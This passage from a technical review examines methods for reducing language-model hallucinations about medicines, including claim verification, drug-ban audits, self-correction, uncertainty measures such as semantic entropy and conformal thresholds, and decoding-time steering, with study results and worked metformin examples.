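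A second model can help decide which claims a person should check. When GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample of the accepted claims, it disputed 11, and the doctor found 3 of those to be wrong. Of 89 claims that both models accepted, 2 were wrong. Eleven claims are too few for a precise estimate, but sending disputed claims to a pharmacist first seems a sensible use of limited time. Checking cost less than two cents per answer in this study.

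### CHECK

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, report that their CHECK system reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3% on questions about clinical trials. For each answer, a language model judges separately whether a database supports the answer and whether the database contradicts it. The two judgments give four possible verdicts.

| | Contradicted | Not contradicted |
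|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Inconsistent evidence or judgement | Fact |
| **Not supported** | Hallucination | Gap in the database |

This design avoids treating a missing fact as a false one. An interaction missing from the database would count as a gap and go to a person for review.

However, the fall from 31% to 0.3% did not come from correcting answers. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B three different amounts of information about 100 trials and asked it 15 questions about each.

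| What the model received | Fact | Hallucination | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% |
| Full original record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% |
| Prepared summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% |

The comparison therefore shows the benefit of supplying a clear document. The 31% figure comes from a model that saw little more than a title, and the full record alone reduced it to 3.6%. Llama models also wrote the summaries, and Llama 3.3 70B both answered the questions and judged the answers against those summaries. An error in a summary could pass unnoticed through all three stages, although people checked samples of the summaries and verdicts.

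CHECK also includes a classifier that doesn't use the database. It compares the probabilities that several models assign to the words of an answer, on the theory that these probabilities vary more when the answer is false. The classifier had an AUC of 0.95, meaning it would rank a random false answer as riskier than a random true one 95% of the time. But its training examples came from answers based on summaries, which were mostly true, and answers based on titles, which were often false, so it may partly have learned to tell those two kinds of answer apart.

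Combining the two methods could help catch errors that the models share. If the database contradicts an answer but the classifier finds nothing unusual, the models may all have learned the same false fact, so CHECK sends the answer to a person. The classifier can also save work by choosing which answers need a second attempt. When GPT-4o reconsidered only the riskiest 40% of its answers to medical exam questions, 12 times each, its overall accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%.

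### An audit for banned drugs

A narrower check tests only whether a recommended drug is still allowed. For *Trust but Verify* (2026), Osama, Amjad and colleagues wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose expected answer was a drug banned by regulators, no longer on the market or under a serious official warning. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.

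Their system uses one model in five roles. A router sends ordinary chat to one role and medical questions to a clinical role, which recommends a treatment. An extractor then identifies the drug and the condition, and an auditor searches the web for bans and withdrawals. If the auditor finds a problem, the clinical role tries again without that drug, up to three times. If every attempt fails, it declines to recommend anything.

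| Model | Chose the unsafe drug, without audit | With audit | Published error rate, without audit | With audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.1% | 34.0% | 99.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 31.1% | 98.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.7% | 31.1% | 94.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6% | 28.2% | 90.3% | 35.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.5% | 26.2% | 99.0% | 35.9% |

The published error rate is higher than the share of answers that chose the unsafe drug, apparently because it counts every definite recommendation as an error, including some that may have been safe.

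By either measure, the audit prevented more than half of the errors. This is a large effect for a method that leaves the model unchanged, and it suggests that a model can usefully check itself when the check adds new information. But the audited models still chose the unsafe drug in 26% to 34% of cases. Between 14% and 26% of the calls to the individual roles failed, which may explain some of these unsafe choices.

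A model can also find a warning and still not act on it. When Osama and colleagues tried a few questions on commercial chatbots with web access, GPT-5.3 recommended a drug after stating that it had been withdrawn.

The test can't show how often the audit would block a suitable drug, because every question was about an unsafe one. Treating serious warnings like bans is also risky. Metformin is a standard treatment for diabetes, even though its US label carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about lactic acidosis. An auditor for everyday use would need to distinguish a withdrawn drug from one that is safe for most patients.

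### Checkers that use fixed rules

A checker with fixed rules gives the same verdict every time and can show which rule a claim broke. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built one to compare summaries with hospital records. It turns each statement into four parts: a subject such as a drug or test, what the statement describes about it, a value and a time. It then matches each statement in the summary with the closest one in the record and applies rules such as these:

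- **Number:** a creatinine of 1.2 in the summary conflicts with 2.1 in the record.
- **Negation:** "antibiotics were not prescribed" conflicts with "treated with IV antibiotics".
- **Time:** events must be in the same order in both texts.
- **Exclusion:** a patient cannot be on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same time.
- **Presence:** an important diagnosis or treatment in the record must also appear in the summary.

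The presence rule catches omissions, which most verifiers miss. The checker uses small language models to match statements with similar meanings, but not to generate text or decide verdicts.

On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. These figures describe how well it recognises supported statements, whereas a safety team needs to know how many unsupported ones it catches. That rate was 69.5%. The published figures imply the following counts:

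| | Checker accepted | Checker rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the record | 2,340 | 502 |
| Not supported | 288 | 656 |

Removing the rejected statements would lower the share of unsupported statements from 25% to 11%, but would also remove 502 supported statements. For a pharmacovigilance report, where each detail may be evidence, showing the rejected statements to a person would be safer than deleting them.

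Fixed rules can also be wrong. One of the checker's rules is that pneumonia implies antibiotics, but viral pneumonia may not need them. The checker also tests only whether a summary is faithful to the patient's record, so a summary that correctly copies a dangerous dose from the record would pass.

### Correcting answers from a knowledge graph

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Self-Refinement-Enhanced Knowledge Retrieval* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tries to correct finished answers using a medical knowledge graph. The system first identifies words the model was uncertain about, then extracts the facts that contain those words and looks for similar facts in the graph. It keeps the original statement if the closest match is similar enough, and otherwise replaces the statement with that match.

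The gains were small. On a truthfulness score from 0 to 1 assigned by GPT-4, LLaMA-7B improved from 0.527 to 0.537. The same model with a different method of choosing words improved from 0.591 to 0.610. Although these models are very old, it is still instructive that LLaMA-7B's score fell to 0.518, lower than with no correction, when the system checked every fact instead of only the uncertain ones.

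The replacement rule probably explains this. Suppose an answer correctly states that metformin can lower vitamin B12, but the graph doesn't contain that fact. The closest match might be that metformin can cause nausea, so the system would replace a true and useful statement about vitamin B12 with one about nausea. The more true statements a system checks, the more chances it has to replace one by mistake. A safer rule would replace a statement only when the graph contradicts it.

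### Correction without outside evidence

Asking a model to review its own answer is simpler because it requires no documents. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and others found that models often failed to improve their answers this way. Some successes reported elsewhere had depended on telling the model which answers were wrong.

More recent results vary by task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers. The table compares logic puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check, with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The last two columns show shares of all questions.

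| Task and model | First answer correct | Revised answer correct | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Logic, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Expert questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

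On the logic puzzles, revision corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no correct ones. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three quarters of its initially correct answers, which suggests that it was often replacing one guess with another. The stronger Gemini model corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and fixing it. In its tests, weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper explains this by arguing that stronger models make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to correct. If that is right, self-review will remove a smaller share of errors as models improve. Review by a different model may do better, as it did in the NOHARM tests.

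Many questions about medicines are more like the expert questions than the logic puzzles. A model can't work out metformin's kidney limit by thinking again, and if it wrote 20 instead of 30, rereading the number wouldn't reveal the error. Other errors are easy to check without a source, including mismatched units, contradictions within an answer and arithmetic slips such as the tenfold error in the meropenem example.

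## Can a system tell when it does not know?

Claim verification needs a source to check against. Without one, a system can still look for signs that the model is guessing and, if those signs are strong, abstain or pass the question to a person. A prompt that permits "I don't know" leaves the model to decide when to abstain, whereas an outside system can measure the model's uncertainty and apply a fixed rule. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose also needs such a measurement.

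### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The most direct signal of uncertainty is the probability the model assigns to its own words. If a model answers a multiple-choice question about the kidney-function limit for metformin with "B" at a probability of 0.45, it assigned more than half the probability to other outputs. Asking the model how confident it is requires less technical access and works with any chatbot.

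*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) compared the two signals on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Nine models answered the questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Every model's typical rating was between 90 and 100. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

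| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

A patient who asks one of these chatbots "are you sure?" therefore learns very little from the reply. Token probabilities are much more useful, but many companies don't release them. The study had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason, and Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowing When to Abstain* that OpenAI withholds token probabilities for its reasoning models.

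Some signs that an answer will be false can be detected before the model has written a word. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, trained small classifiers on the probabilities for the first token and on the model's internal activity at that point. The classifiers predicted false answers with an AUC of up to about 0.80. However, the study used early open models, and the method needs access to internal data that a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

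### Agreement and semantic entropy

A system without that access can ask the model the same question several times. The model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well, while its guesses vary. For example, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's answers about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. The model sometimes named this target and sometimes named a different mutant, G12D.

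Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the variation, because "2,550 mg a day" and "850 mg three times a day" are the same dose. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings differ:

1. The system samples several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other. If they do, they go into the same group.
3. The system calculates the share of answers in each group, p₁ to p_k, and combines the shares:

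SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_k ln p_k)

This version only counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. A fuller version weights each answer by its token probabilities but performs about the same.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for metformin's maximum daily dose. Seven answers mean 2,550 mg, two mean 2,000 mg and one means 3,000 mg. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

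−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Other patterns of ten answers give these values:

| Answers in each group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

An even split between two doses has lower entropy than the 7–2–1 split, even though the 7–2–1 split has a clear majority. Entropy rises when there are more distinct meanings as well as when the majority is weaker, so it can rank questions differently from a simple vote count.

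Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, including questions from the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This multiplies the computation required, since every claim needs several more calls to the model.

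The grouping also takes judgement. In one of their examples, the system put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups, which made a consistent answer look uncertain. The same could happen with "500 mg twice a day" and "500 mg twice a day with meals", because the longer answer implies the shorter one but not the reverse. Small samples can also make an uncertain answer look consistent. If a model gives a different dose 10% of the time, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten samples will all agree.

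### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose a model has learned metformin's old label. Asked ten times which kidney result rules the drug out for men, it gives a creatinine limit of 1.5 mg/dL every time. All ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is zero. A system that rejects answers with entropy above 0.5 would accept this outdated rule and reject the correct maximum dose of 2,550 mg, which scored 0.80.

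Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect errors a model has learned from its training data. This is a serious limitation for medicines, because outdated drug labels cause this kind of error.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) distinguished consistent errors from inconsistent ones by changing prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" when different prompts give about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. On the Med-HALT benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of questions right regardless of the order of the options, but it changed its answer to 61% of the questions at least once. Llama 3 8B Instruct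 had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer to only 31%, so more of its errors were consistent.

One question concerned a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and might have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question with the options reordered would have shown that the first model was guessing, but it would have made the Instruct version's dangerous answer look reliable.

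Ganesh and colleagues tested four common ways of detecting hallucinations on 16 models. The detectors' scores separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones much more reliably than right answers from wrong ones. The models were old, every question was multiple-choice, and the four detectors did not include semantic entropy itself. But the difficulty of telling right answers from wrong ones applies to any method that looks only at the model's output, because nothing in that output shows whether a firmly learned claim is true.

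### How common are unanimous errors?

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often medical answers are consistent but false. The study used a system in which an 8-billion-parameter model answers each question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches for evidence and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The table shows the results of the first round.

| Question set | Questions with eight identical answers | Share of those answers that were wrong |
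|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Agreement was least reliable on the hardest questions. Larger models would make fewer such errors, but the method does not guarantee that their remaining errors would be less consistent.

As a remedy, the researchers challenge unanimous answers. The system searches for documents that support other options, shows them to the model and asks the question eight more times. Across the first three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. No majority changed when the researchers told the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents, so the effect came from the evidence. The challenge is a useful extra signal,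 but it failed to change roughly three quarters or more of the unanimous errors.

### Choosing a threshold

A system needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. It answers when the score falls on the low-risk side of the threshold and abstains otherwise. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate among the answers given, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers.

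The results for GPT-4o in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues show what this costs. The model got 89% of the licensing questions right. With the best threshold for token probability, 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones were above the line. For 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (answered) | 703 | 14 | 717 |
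| Below the threshold (passed to a person) | 187 | 96 | 283 |

Withholding answers whose token probability is below a threshold cuts the error rate from 11% to 2%, but leaves 28% of the questions unanswered. The model would have answered two thirds of those correctly. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same questions, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The threshold was so high that it rounds to 100%, so even a token probability of 98% counted as doubtful. Token probabilities can therefore rank answers well without being accurate estimates of the chance of being right.

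Semantic entropy had greater drawbacks in a test on medical images. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions 15 times. They calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms, which give the 7–2–1 example a score of 0.35, and rejected questions that scored above 0.3.

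| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions answered after filtering | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those | 76.3% | 63.8% |

For GPT-4o, the filter removed about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones. It worked less well for the newer GPT-4.1, whose answers were more consistent. About 57% of GPT-4.1's errors passed the filter, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. On questions about abnormalities, the hardest category, the filter lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 9.7% because it kept a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If models become more consistent faster than they become more accurate, semantic entropy will detect a smaller share of their errors.

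No single threshold suits every question. It makes sense to demand more certainty before answering about digoxin than about loratadine.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Recent models still differ widely in when they abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 on the same 50 synthetic patients, each presented at four stages with between 25% and 100% of the evidence visible. At each stage, a model could give a diagnosis, request one more fact or defer to a doctor. The models were not told how much evidence remained hidden.

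In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose different actions. When all the evidence was visible, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen chose the option to request more information in half of them, although none was left. Compared with a simpler version of the test that offered only diagnosis or abstention, this option prevented some of Qwen's wrong diagnoses but also some of its right ones. A hospital that switches models may therefore change which patients get an answer, even if it keeps the same instructions.

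Machcha and colleagues found that accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain about medical exam questions. Adding an option to abstain increased the models' measured uncertainty far more than deleting details needed to answer the question. A careful pharmacist would instead hesitate most when necessary information, such as the patient's kidney result, was missing.

### Promising a maximum error rate

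A threshold that worked well in one test is not guaranteed to work well in another. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a stated limit, whatever the quality of the model. They need a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers.

The version that Machcha and colleagues used produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time:

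1. For each calibration question, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Find the value q that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is q or less.

In an invented example, q is 0.85, so the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives metformin's kidney limit as 30 with a probability of 0.8 and as 45 with a probability of 0.1, only 30 remains and the system can answer. If the probabilities are 0.5 for 30, 0.3 for 45 and 0.2 for 60, all three remain and the system should abstain. A poor model can still meet the 90% target, but only by keeping so many options that it seldom gives a single answer.

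The guarantee covers all the questions together, so the sets for some kinds of question can be right less often than the guaranteed rate. Suppose the guaranteed rate is 90%, and 60 of 100 questions leave one option, which is right in 51 cases. The other 40 questions leave several options, which include the right one in 39 cases. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, but only 85% of the single answers are right.

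Wang and colleagues therefore limit the error rate among the questions that the system answers. For a given threshold, they count the calibration questions above it, n, and the errors among them, E. They then calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit α:

p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ E]

Here Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent answers that each have a probability α of being wrong. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10% and a system makes four errors on 100 calibration questions. If the true error rate were 10%, four or fewer errors would occur only 2.4% of the time, so the threshold passes at 95% confidence. Five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time, so with five errors the threshold fails. Because the method tests several thresholds, each one needs stronger evidence than in this example.

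With the error rate limited to 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of the whole exam, with an actual error rate of 9.0%. With more calibration questions, it could answer 89% of the unanimous questions under the same limit, but only 22% when the limit was 10%. Even a 10% error rate would be too high for doses of a dangerous drug, and a lower limit requires both a more accurate model and a larger calibration set.

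### New drugs and different patients

The guarantee requires the new questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Statisticians often use a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, under which the order of the calibration and new questions carries no information.

This assumption fails for a drug approved after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model may confuse the drug with a related one that has a similar name and give the same wrong dose every time. Its confidence in that dose is similar to its confidence in a correct answer about an older drug, so the answer passes the threshold. The calibration questions included no such cases, so their low error rate does not show how often the model gets them wrong.

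A system may no longer meet its promised error rate when the mix of patients changes, even if the model performs exactly as before with each kind of patient. In an invented example, 4% of the answers the system gives are wrong for patients with healthy kidneys and 20% for patients with impaired kidneys, so its overall error rate rises when a larger share of its answers concern patients with impaired kidneys.

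| Where the questions come from | Patients with impaired kidneys | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set from general practice | 10% | 5.6% |
| Kidney clinic | 80% | 16.8% |

A system with a 10% limit on its error rate stays within the limit in general practice but exceeds it in the kidney clinic. Even in general practice, the error rate for kidney patients is 20%, which the average hides. Calibrating the system separately for each patient group would reveal this, provided there are enough questions about each.

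Researchers have developed partial corrections. The method in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and it stayed closer to its target than the standard method on a general knowledge test. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a case belongs to. This could help the kidney clinic, since the calibration set includes some kidney patients. For a truly new drug, the calibration set may contain no similar questions. Wang and colleagues advise recalibrating whenever the mix of cases changes. Sending every question about a recently approved drug to a person would also help.

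### Guardrails for safety reports

In pharmacovigilance, a system can check a translated report against the original as well as measuring the model's uncertainty. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested both approaches at the drug company GSK, which receives reports of suspected reactions in many languages. They fine-tuned a small model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives, and then added three checks that leave its weights unchanged:

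- **Unusual documents:** before translation, a program measures how far the document is from known safety reports, using vectors like those in RAG, and flags anything too distant.
- **Drug names:** after translation, a program looks up the drug names in both texts in a dictionary that links brand and generic names. If a name appears in only one of the texts, the report goes for further review.
- **Uncertain words:** the system calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each token and highlights the words where it was highest.

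Safety experts reviewed 210 translations and found many errors for the checks to catch: a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 60%, wrong dates or times in 64%, and a wrong or missing reaction or outcome in 71%. They judged only 35% to be clinically accurate. The model is now old, so these rates don't show how current translation systems perform.

Hakim and colleagues treat an invented drug name as a "never event", a term from hospital safety for a serious error that proper safeguards should always prevent. In a random sample of 20 reports, the name check caught every invented drug name that the experts had found. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, even if all 20 reports had contained an invented name.

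The check missed some misspelled drug names because the misspellings weren't in the dictionary and the correct spelling elsewhere in the report produced a match. It would also miss a translation that attributes a reaction to the wrong one of two drugs, since both names appear in both texts. A similar check for reactions found many mismatches even in human translations, perhaps because reactions often have everyday names.

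The uncertainty flags did less well. The check for unusual documents had an AUC of 0.80 in separating real reports from 25 others, including Wikipedia articles and fake case reports. The average entropy of individual words was higher in clinically accurate translations than in inaccurate ones, the reverse of what a useful flag would show. It was also higher in translations with the right drug information. The researchers suggest that the model may have been most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. A reviewer who read only the highlighted words could therefore have missed the worst errors.

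Token probabilities worked well on exam questions, where the answer is a single letter. In a translated report, much of the entropy may come from the choice between equally good wordings, so a safety team would need to test the signal on its own reports before relying on it. The name check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch an invented drug that the model generated with high confidence.

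## Can the model be steered toward true answers while it generates them?

Most of the methods above work before a model writes or after it finishes. Other methods change the calculation that produces each token. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B, an early open model), and each layer updates long lists of numbers called activations. The model then converts the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. A developer can change either the scores or the activations.

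### Comparing early and late layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, proposed comparing the last layer's probabilities with those of an earlier layer. They reasoned that early layers favour answers that merely sound plausible, while later layers add facts. When a model has to name the capital of Washington State, for example, Seattle is likely from the start, but the probability of Olympia rises in the later layers. DoLa scores each token x by how much its probability has grown:

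score(x) = log(q_N(x) / q_M(x))

At each step, the program picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. Each token's new probability is then proportional to q_N/q_M, where q_N is its probability from the last layer and q_M is its probability from the chosen earlier layer.

Suppose the text so far is "The maximum daily dose of metformin is", and each dose is a single token. With invented figures:

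| | 2,550 mg (right) | 2,000 mg (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer (q_M) | 10% | 40% |
| Last layer (q_N) | 40% | 45% |
| q_N / q_M | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| New probability | 78% | 22% |

The wrong dose has a slightly higher probability in the last layer, but DoLa picks the right one because its probability grew by a larger factor between the earlier layer and the last. A cut-off excludes any token whose last-layer probability is less than a tenth of the highest, which here means below 4.5%. Without the cut-off, a nonsensical token that rose from 0.001% to 0.1% would have a ratio of 100 and score higher than both doses.

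DoLa fails if the wrong dose's probability grows by a larger factor between the earlier layer and the final one. If the probability of the wrong dose, 2,000 mg, rose from 5% to 45% and that of the correct dose, 2,550 mg, rose from 20% to 40%, DoLa would give the wrong dose a probability of 82%. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation that a model acquired in training.

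On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models. In the model with 33 billion weights, however, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. That model had often replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, and DoLa cut such replies from 38.1% to 8.2%. Declining to answer may be safer when the question is about a drug dose.

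*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) later tested DoLa on ten models. Apart from the first LLaMA and another early model, Pythia, the models gained little or nothing. On one multiple-choice measure, Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The paper also identified a scoring flaw in the original study that could favour answers because of their length. The original study had reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 for LLaMA-7B on the same measure, but correct scoring reduced the second figure to 0.52. In the models examined more closely, the probabilities of right and wrong answers started to rise at the same layer. In the metformin example, both doses might have a probability of 1% in the earlier layer, and dividing by 1% would leave the wrong dose ahead.

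*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested DoLa on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that has had the further training chatbots receive. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, the best of seven DoLa settings scored 60.0%, compared with 61.0% for ordinary decoding and 73.0% for chain-of-thought. These scores depend heavily on the grader. On the full question set, the same answers from ordinary decoding scored 61.1% with one model as judge and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra.

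Answers about rare facts may be especially hard to improve this way. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among versions that preserved at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong. The paper attributes this to intermediate layers containing little about rare facts, so that subtracting their scores mostly adds noise. If so, DoLa is unlikely to help with an obscure contraindication.

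### Comparing answers with and without a document

Context-aware decoding compares two runs of the same model, one with a document in the prompt and one without. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that rely on memory even when the prompt contains the answer. In their example, LLaMA received a text listing Argentina's three World Cup wins and still answered "Two". The method adjusts each token's score as follows:

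new score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

A larger α gives the document more influence, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the new probability is proportional to

p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

Suppose a model has learned a maximum dose of 2,000 mg and now receives the current metformin label. With α = 1 and invented figures:

| | 2,550 mg (right) | 2,000 mg (wrong) |
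|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 20% | 70% |
| With the label | 40% | 50% |
| p_with × (p_with / p_without) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| New probability | 69% | 31% |

The label alone does not change the model's first choice, but it makes 2,550 mg twice as likely, and the method amplifies that change.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding by replacing the answer in a document with a random name and asking models for the answer given in the document. LLaMA-30B gave the substituted name 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. The method also made news summaries more faithful to their sources. All the models tested are now old.

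This emphasis on the document is useful in pharmacovigilance, where it makes a model less likely to "correct" an overdose when summarising a report. It can be harmful when the model answers a patient's question, because if the search has returned metformin's pre-2016 label, the method pushes the model toward the old creatinine limit. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that the method can make the same answer more faithful to the document and less factual.

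*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested related methods that change a model's activations so that it relies more on the supplied text. Accuracy rose when the text contained updated information, but every method lowered it significantly when the text was irrelevant. This is a serious drawback for RAG, which often retrieves irrelevant passages.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Inference-time intervention changes the activations themselves. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the observation that a model's activations can indicate whether an answer is true even when the model writes a false one. They looked for this signal in the attention heads, which pass information between tokens:

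1. They paired the TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, ran all 5,918 pairs through the model and recorded each head's activations at the last token.
2. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is true. The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time.
3. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each chosen head, they averaged the activations for true answers and for false ones. The direction from the false average to the true average is the "truthful" direction, θ.
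5. Whenever the model writes a token, the program shifts each chosen head's activations x in that direction:

x′ = x + α × σ × θ

Here σ is how much the head's activations normally vary in that direction, and α is the strength of the push. A real head has over a hundred activations, but this example uses two. If the average is (4, 5) for true answers and (1, 1) for false ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives θ = (0.6, 0.8). With σ = 0.1 and α = 15, the program adds (0.9, 1.2), so activations of (2, 3) become (2.9, 4.2).

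In the original experiments, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For plain LLaMA-7B, it rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, less than the 49.5% achieved by putting worked examples in the prompt instead. The directions found on TruthfulQA also raised accuracy on three other sets of questions, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often.

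As with DoLa, the gains did not reappear in Sun's test of a newer model. The best setting answered 56 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 58 for ordinary decoding. This shows no benefit, but such a small difference, measured with a new implementation of the method, does not prove harm. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that the original method applies the same strength to every answer, which can make correct answers wrong, and reports better results when the strength varies. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests steering methods at one fixed setting, as a real service would probably use them, and finds that earlier evaluations often overestimate how reliable these methods are.

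### Tests on medical questions

There is very little evidence on whether steering makes models more accurate about drugs. Researchers have tried steering on medical exam questions and patient records, and *CCD* (2025) applies contrastive decoding to radiology reports. But none of these studies reports separately how well steering corrects errors about doses, contraindications or interactions.

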